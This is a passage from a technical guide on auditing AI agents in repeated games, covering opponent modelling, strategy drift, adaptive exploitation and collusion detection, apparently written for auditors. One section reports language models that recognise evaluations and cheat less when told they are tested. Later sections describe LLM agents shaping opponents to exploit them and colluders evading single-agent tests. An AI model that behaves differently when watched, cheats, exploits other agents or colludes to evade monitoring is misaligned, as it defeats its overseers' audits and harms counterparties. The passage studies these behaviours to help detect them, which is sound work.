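Passive observation can be enough to show that an agent is exploitable. If the record covers every situation that a winning reply would lead to, and the target plays steadily in those situations, the auditor can use the confidence set described earlier to report a minimum exploitability. Foster's models without the tool would fail such a check quickly. Ordinary records are also the best evidence of how much an agent has lost to the opponents it meets.

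Watching an agent's ordinary dealings can't show that it is hard to exploit unless those dealings cover every situation an opponent could create. If a situation never arose, the confidence set still includes strategies that play as badly as possible in it, so an auditor who reports low exploitability is relying mostly on an assumption about how the agent would play there.

Deliberate test play is therefore necessary when the auditor wants to approve an agent, when a rare failure could do great damage, or when the weakness may depend on something that ordinary partners don't vary. Foster had to change the listing order to discover that the order decided the models' choices at k = 2. In a market where every offer has the same layout, the same habit would have looked like a stable preference. A useful test would vary labels, order, wording and stakes, make moves that normal partners avoid, and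 include an attacker that searches for a winning reply.

The test has to use the agent as its owner deploys it, with the same prompt, tools, settings and typical memory. Foster's results for the same models differed enough with and without random numbers that testing the bare model could lead to the wrong verdict. Even a thorough search can miss weaknesses, as the later attacks on Go programs showed, so the auditor should report how long it searched and by what methods. The result applies only to the version tested, and a change to the model, prompt or tools may require a new test.

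## What if the other agent's strategy changes over time?

Model updates, new instructions and a growing memory can all change how an agent plays. These changes may have nothing to do with the modeller, but they make part of its record of the agent's play out of date.

Suppose a target plays rock in 80% of rounds, and paper and scissors in 10% each. After 200 rounds, a modeller that started from (1, 1, 1) has counts of about (161, 21, 21), plays paper and wins 0.7 a round. The target then changes to 80% scissors, with 10% each for rock and paper. The best reply is now rock. But after k more rounds, the modeller's expected counts are (161 + 0.1k, 21 + 0.1k, 21 + 0.8k), so its estimated payoffs, multiplied by the total count, are:

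- Paper (r − s): 140 − 0.7k
- Rock (s − p): 0.7k

Rock overtakes paper only when k reaches 100. Until then the modeller keeps playing paper and loses 0.7 a round, which adds up to about half of the 140 it had won. If the target had kept its first strategy for 2,000 rounds, the delay would have been about 1,000 rounds.

### Discounting old rounds

The simplest remedy is to shrink every count by a fixed percentage before adding each new observation. With a discount of 5% a round, an action from 14 rounds ago has about half the weight of the latest one. The total weight approaches a limit of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 as the modeller keeps watching.

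In the example, the discounted counts are about (16, 2, 2) when the target changes. After k rounds, the weight on rock has fallen to 2 + 14 × 0.95ᵏ and the weight on scissors has risen to 16 − 14 × 0.95ᵏ. The modeller switches to playing rock when 0.95ᵏ falls below 2/3, which takes about 8 rounds.

| Discount per round | Maximum total weight | Standard deviation of a probability near one half | Rounds before the modeller switches |
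|---|---|---|---|
| None | No maximum | 0.04 after 200 rounds, and still falling | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.05 at best | 36 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.11 at best | 8 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.20 at best | 2 |

Faster forgetting makes the modeller easier to mislead by chance. At a forgetting rate of 20%, the modeller changes its reply if the target plays scissors twice in a row, even if the target still plays rock 80% of the time.

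The cap on evidence is a more serious problem for an auditor. Discounting by 5% a round limits the evidence to the equivalent of twenty observations. The earlier record of 50 rocks, 30 papers and 20 scissors gave odds of 21 to 1 against equilibrium play, but twenty observations in the same proportions give a Bayes factor of 0.39, which slightly favours it. An auditor who discounts at this rate may therefore never find a weakness of this size.

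Discounting also works badly when the modeller keeps a separate counter for each situation. If a situation arises once in 100 rounds and the modeller discounts every counter in every round, that situation's counter loses over 99% of its weight before the situation arises again. The modeller can instead discount each counter only when its situation arises, but the counts may then describe how the agent played before its last update.

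The poker program Vexbot discounts its records in this way. Bard objects that forgetting can discard valuable information when an agent's future behaviour depends on its past. For example, suppose a seller cuts its prices at the end of every month. A modeller that forgets within two weeks has to relearn this each month, but one that keeps a separate counter for month-end can predict the cuts.

### Looking for a break in the record

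Change-point detection assumes that the target keeps to one strategy, then switches abruptly to another. The modeller keeps the old counts, but also starts a fresh (1, 1, 1) counter for each round at which a change might have happened. It then compares how well each counter predicts the actions that follow.

Suppose the first ten rounds after the change in the example contain eight scissors, one rock and one paper. A fresh counter assigns this run about 59,000 times the probability that the old counts do. If the modeller thinks the target has a 1% chance of changing after any round, the prior odds of a change at that point are 1 to 99. The posterior odds are then about 600 to 1 in favour of a change, and the modeller can drop the old counts. Evidence about the new strategy can then accumulate without a cap, which is the main advantage over discounting.

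Small changes take longer to find. If the target moved from long-standing equilibrium play to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the same calculation would typically need about 175 rounds to reach 20 to 1. Gradual drift is even harder to find, because no single round divides the record into two steady parts.

An auditor who knows when the owner updated the agent can start new counts at that point and use the old ones, scaled down, as a prior. For example, an auditor who thinks the new version probably resembles the old one could divide the old counts of (161, 21, 21) by 10, so that about 20 new observations would be enough to outweigh them.

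### Following a moving strategy

Bard's thesis treats the target's strategy as something that moves and that the modeller has to track. The update has one more part than ordinary Bayesian inference:

new belief in x ∝ P(observed hand | x) × ∫ P(x | x′) × (old belief in x′) dx′

Here x′ is the target's previous strategy and x is its current one. The motion model P(x | x′) gives the probability of switching from x′ to x. If the target never changes strategy, the integral equals the old belief in x, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

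The integral is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so Bard uses a particle filter. It represents the belief by a set of candidate strategies, called particles, and repeats three steps after each hand:

1. Move each particle at random, according to the motion model.
2. Weight each particle by the probability of the observed hand under that strategy.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights.

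The modeller then plays a best response to the average particle. Bard tried two motion models. In the switching model, the target has a fixed chance of switching to a random strategy after each hand. In the drifting model, each of its probabilities changes by a small random amount. With 1,000 particles and a 1% chance of switching, about ten particles switch after each hand, so a few may already be close to the target's new strategy when the target switches.

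The tests used two-player Kuhn poker, with the modeller in the first seat. Bard ran the filter against one fixed opponent, four that switched and four that drifted, for 1,000 hands each, and repeated every match 5,000 times. An equilibrium strategy would lose about $55 per match, while the best fixed reply to random play would break even. With the right motion model and rate of change, the filter made money against all nine opponents. When it assumed a 0.2% chance of switching and the true chance was 10%, it lost money but still finished more than $48 ahead of equilibrium play.

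A modeller would rarely know the rate of change. Bard therefore also had each particle count its switches, which gives a posterior over the switching rate in the form of a beta distribution, the two-action case of the Dirichlet. A similar method estimated the size of the drift. With these additions, using the wrong kind of model (drift for an opponent that switched, or switching for one that drifted) never cost more than $9 a match compared with using the right kind.

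That is encouraging, but Kuhn poker suits the method unusually well because two numbers describe the second player's whole strategy. Bard notes that the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The motion models also assume that the target's next strategy depends only on its current one, and not on anything the modeller does. If a target switches to a new random strategy often enough, its past play reveals almost nothing about its next action. Bard points out that no modelling method can be expected to do better than zero against such a target in this game.

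A particle filter can also become overconfident. If the motion model allows too little movement, repeated resampling copies the same few particles until almost none remain in other parts of the space. The filter then responds slowly when the target changes. Bard found that assuming somewhat more change than occurs usually makes the filter more robust.

### Why a confident posterior can be wrong

When the modeller in the opening example finally switches to rock, its posterior mean for the target's probability of playing rock is 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The true probability is 0.10. The narrow posterior is correct if the target has a fixed strategy, but the calculation doesn't test that assumption. Bayes' rule always divides a total probability of 1 among the strategies in the prior, even if all of them are wrong.

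Suppose a modeller considers only two candidate strategies for the target, 80% rock or 80% scissors, with 10% for each other action, and thinks them equally likely at first. In 100 rounds, the target plays rock 12 times, paper 80 times and scissors 8 times. Both candidates give paper the same probability, so the 80 paper rounds don't favour either. The target played rock four more times than scissors, which favours the first candidate by 8⁴, or 4,096 to 1. The modeller is now 99.98% sure that the target's strategy is 80% rock, although the target mostly played paper.

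*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies agents that model another agent by holding beliefs over a set of possible behaviours, called types. A type can be any program that turns the history of play into action probabilities, so a type can itself learn and change. The paper also considers modelled agents that switch at random between several simple types, as people might. It shows that the usual posterior can lead to incorrect beliefs. A richer set of types helps, but the posterior still only compares the types in that set.

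### Testing whether the model fits at all

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, propose a test that needs no alternative hypothesis. The modeller states a hypothesis that gives the target's action probabilities in each round, based on the history so far. These probabilities may change from round to round. The test then works as follows:

1. Record the target's real actions.
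2. For each round, draw an action from the hypothesis, given the real history up to that point. This produces a simulated sequence.
3. Score both sequences by how well they fit the hypothesis, and average the difference between the scores over time.
4. Draw more simulated sequences, usually 50, and compare each with the first simulated sequence in the same way. This shows how large a difference to expect if the hypothesis is correct.
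5. Fit a curve to those differences. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side.
6. Divide the height of the curve at the real difference by its maximum height, and reject the hypothesis if the result is below 0.01.

The first of the three scores is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the action played, divided by the probability of its most likely action and averaged over the rounds. For the hypothesis "80% rock, 10% paper, 10% scissors", a target that plays this way would average 0.83. After the change to 80% scissors, the average over the new rounds would be 0.21. The second score measures how far the probability of the action played is from the probabilities of other actions drawn from the hypothesis. The third compares the overall frequency of each action with the frequency that the hypothesis predicts.

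Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested targets whose action probabilities changed at random in every round, regardless of what anyone else did. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision in nearly every round, even with 20 actions. The frequency score on its own almost always failed to reject wrong hypotheses, because all these targets played each action about equally often over a long record.

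They then ran the test on targets that adapt to the other player, using 78 games with two actions per player. The test still usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it had mixed success rejecting wrong ones. Some targets were decision trees, which choose a branch based on the other player's past actions. If a wrong hypothesis differs from the truth only on branches that play never reaches, scores can't detect the error. When the other player acted at random and so reached more branches, the test rejected many more of the wrong hypotheses, especially for decision trees. Accuracy stayed relatively low for neural network targets, partly because two different networks could have almost identical action probabilities.

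When the test rejects the model, the modeller has a reason to rebuild it or fall back on a safe strategy. But the reported accuracy is the share of rounds in which the test decided correctly, not the share of interactions without a false alarm. An auditor who acts on the first rejection could therefore raise far more false alarms than the 1% threshold suggests. Sequential Bayes factors avoid this problem. The test also assumes that the modeller's information determines everything relevant that the target knows, which may be false for a language-model agent with a private prompt or memory.

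### When the agent behaves differently in tests

Active testing can reach branches that ordinary play misses, but an agent may behave differently in a test than in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow these models to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

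This figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own audits and scored 43% of transcripts as cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

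A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task's prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task and took only a few days, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other settings. Still, an auditor who found that the wording made little difference to Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of its successor.

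Such a shift can make a baseline from tests badly misleading. Suppose an agent breaks a market's rules in 7% of 1,000 test dealings and in 34% of its first 100 live ones. An auditor who pools the counts gets 104 violations in 1,100 dealings, or 9.5%, which hides most of the increase. An auditor who treats the 7% as a fixed null hypothesis will quickly find that the live record doesn't fit, but cannot tell from the counts whether the owner changed the agent after the test or the same agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

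The gap could also be in the opposite direction, since an agent that expects a safety test might make generous concessions to seem cooperative, and so look more exploitable than it is in real trading. The size of the gap depends on how often the agent suspects a test both in tests and in live use, but the 96% figure covers only tests. The baseline may hold if the agent is equally suspicious in both. But if it rarely suspects a test in live use, only about 40 of 1,000 test runs like AISI's would match that lack of suspicion, and even those may not be typical of live dealings.

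The auditor should therefore keep separate counts for test and live play, and give the test counts little weight as a prior for live behaviour until the two have agreed for some time. It can also replay real dealings as tests and check whether the agent's action frequencies match those in the originals. If they differ, the auditor needs a new baseline from live records, though these will miss the rare situations the tests were meant to reach.

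## What if the other agent adapts to being modelled?

A target's strategy can drift, which accidentally makes the modeller's record out of date. The target can also mislead the modeller deliberately, because a Bayesian best response is a fixed calculation that anyone who has seen the same rounds can repeat.

### A target that tracks the modeller's counts

Suppose a modeller plays rock-paper-scissors, starting with a Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) prior over the target's moves. It always plays the best response to its counts, and plays paper when the replies tie. The target keeps the same counts, works out the modeller's next move and plays whatever beats it.

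| Round | Counts before the round (rock, paper, scissors) | Modeller plays | Target plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | Paper (tie) | Scissors |
| 2 | (1, 1, 2) | Rock | Paper |
| 3 | (1, 2, 2) | Scissors | Rock |
| 4 | (2, 2, 2) | Paper (tie) | Scissors |

The counts are equal again after three rounds, so the pattern repeats. The target keeps cycling through scissors, paper, rock and wins every round.

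The modeller has lost all 60 rounds, yet its posterior mean for the target is exactly the equilibrium strategy. An auditor who applies the earlier Bayes factor to the target's 20 rocks, 20 papers and 20 scissors gets odds of 26 to 1 in favour of equilibrium play. The modeller's own actions are just as even, so it passes the same test. The problem shows up only when the auditor looks at the pairs of actions. Just three of the nine possible pairs occur, and an equilibrium player would win 60 rounds in a row with a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸.

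A modeller that kept a separate counter for each of the target's possible last actions would soon detect this cycle, as it would the earlier strict rotation, but the target can track those three counters as well. It then wins every round again, and after a few rounds its play settles into a nine-round cycle: scissors, paper, paper, rock, paper, scissors, rock, rock, scissors. Each action appears three times and follows every action, including itself, exactly once, so the conditional frequencies are uniform too. A modeller that looked two actions back would detect the nine-round cycle, but a target that tracked its nine counters would move to a cycle of 27 rounds. The modeller needs more data for each extra step of memory, while the target only has to repeat the modeller's arithmetic.

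*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains that every forecasting rule has this problem. Against any rule, an opponent with two actions, Left and Right, can play Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round.

The target can win every round this way only if it knows the modeller's rule, prior and tie-break, and the modeller's reply is not random. A modeller that randomises is harder to beat, but a patient target may still exploit how the modeller learns.

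### How much can a target extract?

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies repeated games between a learner and an opponent who knows how the learner learns. Here, the modeller is the learner and the target is the opponent.

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the target can earn per round by publicly committing to a mixed strategy. The modeller best-responds to that strategy and breaks ties in the target's favour. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the target's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game it equals the value of the game.

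A learning method has no regret if, over a long game, it does almost as well per round as the best single action would have done in hindsight. Deng and colleagues prove that a target can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mix of the others). The target plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's single best reply. Every other reply then gives the learner a lower payoff, so a no-regret learner must mostly stop using them.

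Some learners are more exploitable than this. Deng and colleagues call a method mean-based if it almost never plays an action that would have earned clearly less so far than another action. More exactly, over T rounds, if one action would have earned over γT less than another so far, the method plays the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Bayesian best response with a Dirichlet prior meets this definition. Let αₐ be the pseudo-count for the target's action a, nₐ the number of times the target has played it, and u(a, j) the modeller's payoff from reply j. The modeller picks the reply with the highest score:

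Σₐ (αₐ + nₐ) u(a, j) = Σₐ αₐ u(a, j) + (what j would have earned so far)

The first term on the right comes from the prior and never changes. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the pseudo-counts total A, the prior can alter the comparison between two replies by at most 2A. The modeller therefore never plays a reply whose total payoff against the observed moves is more than 2A below the best reply's, and 2A becomes negligible compared with T as T grows.

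Deng and colleagues give an example of a game in which the modeller can earn more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. The target, which is the learner, has two actions and the modeller has three. Each cell gives the target's payoff and then the modeller's. This version uses 0.1 where theirs has a vanishingly small number.

| | Modeller plays Left | Modeller plays Mid | Modeller plays Right |
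|---|---|---|---|
| Target plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Target plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The target's Stackelberg value is 0. The target wants to play Bottom while the modeller plays Right. But if the target commits to Bottom more than half the time, the modeller's best response is Mid, and the target loses 2. If the target commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 however the modeller replies.

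A target that changes its play over time can do much better. Suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a Bayesian modeller that starts from pseudo-counts of (1, 1) and plays Right when replies tie.

| Rounds | Target plays | Modeller plays | Target's total | Modeller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Top | Right | −20 | 0 |
| 11–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 49 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
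| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

The target earns 880, or 0.88 a round. In the second half the modeller should play Mid, but the 500 earlier rounds of Top make it estimate a lower payoff for Mid than for Right. The estimates become equal only when the counts of Top and Bottom are level, which happens as the game ends. Discounting old rounds would defeat this plan, but it would not have helped in the rock-paper-scissors cycle, because a target can track discounted counts just as easily.

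If the modeller had played Mid every time it played Right, it would have gained 440. The usual measure misses this because it only compares the modeller's result with what each single action would have earned. The modeller finished with −1, and the best single action would have earned 0, so a test based on this comparison, like the sequential test of Gauthier and colleagues, would find almost nothing wrong.

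This kind of loss is called swap regret. It is how much more the learner could have earned by replacing every use of an action with another action, choosing the replacement separately for each action. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret becomes negligible, the target cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. This is because, if we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to a best response to the target's average play in that group. The target therefore earns no more in that group than it would by committing to that average, which is at most its Stackelberg value.

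The same cap holds against any no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. It doesn't apply to a Bayesian best responder in rock-paper-scissors, because that modeller is mean-based but has regret. The modeller lost 1 per round against the three-round cycle, while any fixed action would have averaged 0.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that low swap regret is also necessary to hold an opponent to the Stackelberg value. For any learning method that can suffer a swap regret of R, they construct a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value. They also consider learners with private information that changes from round to round, such as what an item is worth to a buyer. Even if such a learner runs a separate no-swap-regret method for each possible piece of private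 information, the opponent can still earn more than the corresponding Stackelberg value in some games.

An auditor that knows what the alternatives would have paid can compute an agent's swap regret from a trading record without assuming that either side is stationary. High swap regret shows that the agent repeatedly chose badly in a recognisable set of rounds, but not that the other side planned it.

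### When each side models the other

The targets discussed so far knew the modeller's rule. Two agents that model each other usually start without knowing each other's rules, but Bayesian learning might let them infer these.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can learn to predict each other even when both adapt. In their theorem, a strategy is a complete plan that gives action probabilities after every possible history, so an agent that learns and reacts still has a single fixed strategy. Each player starts with a prior over the other's plans and best-responds to it. If each prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the plan the other is actually using (a condition known as a "grain of truth"), both players' forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

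A Dirichlet prior over fixed action probabilities covers only strategies that ignore history, so it assigns zero probability to the strategy of a target that reacts to the modeller. More data cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

Nachbar found that a richer prior, which seems the obvious remedy, creates a conflict between predicting well and replying well. His example uses matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and gives each plan some probability. Either player could learn to predict any of these plans. But the natural best response is to watch the other's first move and then play the winning reply to it forever, which is not one of the three plans.

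Suppose the first round is heads for the matcher and tails for the other player. The matcher now expects tails and switches to tails for good. The other player expects heads and stays on tails, so the coins match in every later round. The other player has seen one head followed by only tails, which rules out both constant plans, so it becomes certain that the matcher is tossing a fair coin. It has no reason to change its own play if it believes that.

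Nachbar's theorem generalises this to sets of plans chosen without favouring any particular outcome, such as all plans that remember at most the last few rounds, or all that a finite computer program can carry out. In games like matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every plan in such a set and also find a best response inside it. Adding more complicated plans to the set makes the best responses more complicated too.

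In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) drop the assumption that players are Bayesian. They change each payoff in matching pennies by a small random amount that only the player who receives it knows. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use. Play also fails to approach equilibrium.

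The proof is short for players who look only one round ahead. If one player is certain to play heads and the other predicts it, the other's best reply is also certain. But no pair of certain moves suits both players, so accurate prediction requires at least one of them to randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. Each history leads to one forecast, and there are only finitely many histories at any time, so if the payoffs are drawn at random, there is zero probability that the two expected payoffs will be exactly equal. Foster and Young's proof for players who plan ahead is much longer.

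The theorem depends on players reacting to the slightest difference in payoff. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that a version of fictitious play with some randomness in the replies does approach equilibrium in matching pennies. Real agents are rarely exact optimisers, so the theorem doesn't show that they are unpredictable.

Norman also argues that Nachbar requires too much, since players only need to predict what a sensible opponent would do. In a coordination game, where both players gain by choosing the same action, an opponent who mismatches forever hurts itself, and a player loses nothing by never learning to predict it. With this weaker requirement, Norman shows that Bayesian players can learn to coordinate, in one example starting from a uniform prior over all plans up to a known memory length. But in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors,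 an opponent who defeats a player's forecasts also maximises its own winnings, so the conflict remains, at least for players who care little about the future.

These theorems limit the players more than they limit an auditor who only watches. Foster and Young note that an observer may see clear regularities in average behaviour even when the players cannot predict each other, and Nachbar mentions cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst but that the players miss. The auditor's forecasts don't affect play unless the agents know which patterns the auditor is looking for, in which case they can avoid those patterns.

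### An argument that reasoning agents will settle down

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Because a language model samples its output, Kang assumes that it uses Thompson sampling, meaning that it draws one hypothesis from its posterior and plays a best response to it.

With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss from doing this is at most the probability that two independent draws from the posterior would differ. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. The agent therefore behaves increasingly like an exact best responder as evidence accumulates. Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

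Kang's simulations used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in each of five games, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds per game and method. The results agreed with the theory. Agents that only predicted the next move could reach equilibria of the single-round game, but agents had to choose among long-term plans to sustain cooperation through the threat of later punishment.

The theorem requires three conditions that an auditor of a real market could seldom check. Each agent must have a finite list of possible opponents that includes the true one. The observed play must eventually rule out every hypothesis that would call for a different reply. The game must also not be like rock-paper-scissors, where Norman's conflict remains. In the simulations, Kang supplied short lists of deterministic strategies, so a single unexpected action was enough to rule out a wrong hypothesis.

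Even if the conditions hold, a stable outcome can be harmful. In the cooperative equilibrium of one of the five games, two firms take turns running promotions and punish any departure with a price war.

### Replies that limit the loss

A modeller can still use its model cautiously if the target might adapt. In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a way to do this in poker, called the restricted Nash response. The modeller assumes that the target follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the modeller most, then chooses the reply with the best average result.

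Take the rock-paper-scissors target that plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each.

| Trust in the model (p) | Reply | Average winnings if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

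The middle reply keeps two-thirds of the possible winnings and carries a third of the risk. Adding some rock helps because rock beats scissors, which a target would use against paper.

In the earlier king-and-jack poker game, suppose the modeller predicts that the target will bet big with every card. If the prediction is right, the modeller loses $0.75 a hand by calling a quarter of the big bets, as in equilibrium, and breaks even by calling them all. But if the target stops bluffing, always calling loses $4.50 a hand. The restricted Nash response therefore calls every big bet only if p is above 5/6, and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy.

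Safe exploitation, which Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed, doesn't require choosing p. The modeller starts with equilibrium play and risks only what the target has already given away through mistakes. Suppose the target bets small with a king, which earns it $2 against equilibrium play. A big bet would have averaged $3.50, so the target has given away $1.50. In the next hand, the modeller can call a big bet with 40% probability instead of 25%. Even if the target has a king again and bets big, the extra expected loss is $1.50, which the earlier mistake covers.

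The modeller can safely risk only its expected gains from the target's mistakes, because its actual winnings may come from lucky cards. It therefore cannot exploit every weakness safely. For example, bluffing too often does not lower the target's average payoff against equilibrium play, so this weakness gives the modeller nothing it can safely risk. In rock-paper-scissors, every action averages 0 against an equilibrium player, so safe exploitation is impossible.

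Both methods protect a player's money. They do nothing to correct an auditor's estimate of an adaptive target's strategy.

### Language models that shape their opponents

Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on what the other agent will learn to do. Experiments have shown that a language model can learn to do this to another model and profit from it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models (Gemma 2, with two billion parameters) to play simple two-action games.

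The ordinary learner saw the last round's actions and updated its weights after every 20-round episode to increase its own score. The shaper also saw a running tally of outcomes, and it updated only after five episodes, using its total score across all of them. Its training therefore rewarded moves that paid off later by changing how the other agent learned. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. These are the average payoffs per round:

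| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (going straight pays only if the other swerves) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (both gain most by hunting stag together) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The other agent's payoff ended up far below the 1 it could have had by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues got similar results against opponents with different starting habits. Giving one agent extra information about past play, without the longer training horizon, did not produce the effect. Shaping can also help both agents, as it did in the stag hunt.

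The experiment used one small model, single-word moves and opponents whose weights changed during play. Many deployed agents keep fixed weights and adapt only through their memory, and these results don't show whether shaping works as well on them. An agent whose owner retrains it on its trading record is closer to the tested opponents.

The matching pennies result is the most awkward for an auditor because two ordinary learners scored almost evenly against each other. An auditor who tested such a learner only against ordinary opponents would have learned little about how badly it could lose to a shaper. A useful test would need an opponent that keeps playing while the agent learns, and that plans across several of the agent's updates.

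Checking each player's move frequencies would not have revealed the exploitation either. The shaper won about 99.5% of rounds, and its two winning outcomes, both heads and both tails, came up equally often, so each player chose heads about half the time, as in equilibrium. An auditor could detect the exploitation only by comparing the two players' records, because two players tossing fair coins independently would match in all 20 rounds of a game only about once in a million games.

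## Can action records show that two agents collude?

Collusion involves coordination between agents, so an auditor has to compare their records to find it. Suppose two bidders meet in 40 auctions, and each can bid $10 or $20. In 20 auctions the first bids $10 and the second bids $20, and in the other 20 they swap. A modeller who keeps a separate Dirichlet distribution for each bidder, starting from (1, 1), ends with (21, 21) for both. Each bidder then seems to choose between the two amounts at random, and neither distribution shows that their bids never match.

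If the bidders alternated strictly, the order of either record would reveal the pattern, as it did for the strict rotation in rock-paper-scissors. They can avoid this by letting a shared random number decide whose turn it is. Each record then looks exactly like a series of coin tosses. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The colluders coordinate through a new random draw each round, while each one's own bids have the same distribution as under competition. Any test that uses only one bidder's history therefore raises an alarm exactly as often for colluders as for honest bidders.

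In a simulation with 20,000 rounds and perfect coordination, a set of single-bidder tests with a 5% threshold raised an alarm 2% of the time, while a test of pairs of bidders always raised one. Colluders who reuse part of the previous round's draw are easier to detect with single-bidder tests, because each one's bids then depend on its own earlier bids.

### Counting pairs of actions

The auditor can treat each pair of actions as one outcome and put a single Dirichlet on the four possible pairs. Let a, b, c and d be the number of rounds with (low, low), (low, high), (high, low) and (high, high), and let n be their total. With a pseudo-count of 1 for each pair, the probability of the record is

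P(joint) = 6 · a! · b! · c! · d! / (n + 3)!

If the bidders act independently, each has its own uniform prior over the chance of bidding low, and the probability is

P(independent) = [(a + b)! (c + d)! / (n + 1)!] × [(a + c)! (b + d)! / (n + 1)!]

The Bayes factor for dependence is the first probability divided by the second. *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables* (Jamil, Ly and colleagues, 2016) gives an equivalent formula. The table shows the Bayes factor for several records of 40 rounds.

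| Joint record | Each agent's own record | Bayes factor for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite actions in every round | 20 low, 20 high | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same action in every round | 20 low, 20 high | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Opposite actions in 30 rounds | 20 low, 20 high | 78 |
| Each pair in 10 rounds | 20 low, 20 high | 0.55 |
| Both high in every round | 40 high | 0.14 |

The first four records give identical counts if the auditor counts each agent's actions separately. Counting the pair of actions in each round distinguishes the records quickly. Eight rounds of perfect turn-taking are enough to give odds of 34 to 1 that the agents' actions are dependent.

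The factor doesn't show who gains. If the winner of the auction pays its own bid, the seller gets $20 every time under turn-taking, compared with an average of $17.50 under independent coin tosses and $15 under identical bids. These bidders therefore pay more by taking turns than by tossing coins. Xu and colleagues make the same point for bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the average winning bid is 1/2 if the bidders bid alike, 2/3 if they act independently and 3/4 if one bids high whenever the other bids low. The ranking reverses if the winner pays the losing bid, because turn-taking then brings the price down to $10. Before calling dependence collusion, an auditor has to work out its effect on payoffs under the market's rules.

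### Steady high prices

Now suppose the agents are two sellers who both price high in all 40 rounds. The factor is 6 × 41 / (43 × 42), or 0.14, which favours independence by about 7 to 1. After 400 such rounds it would favour independence by 67 to 1.

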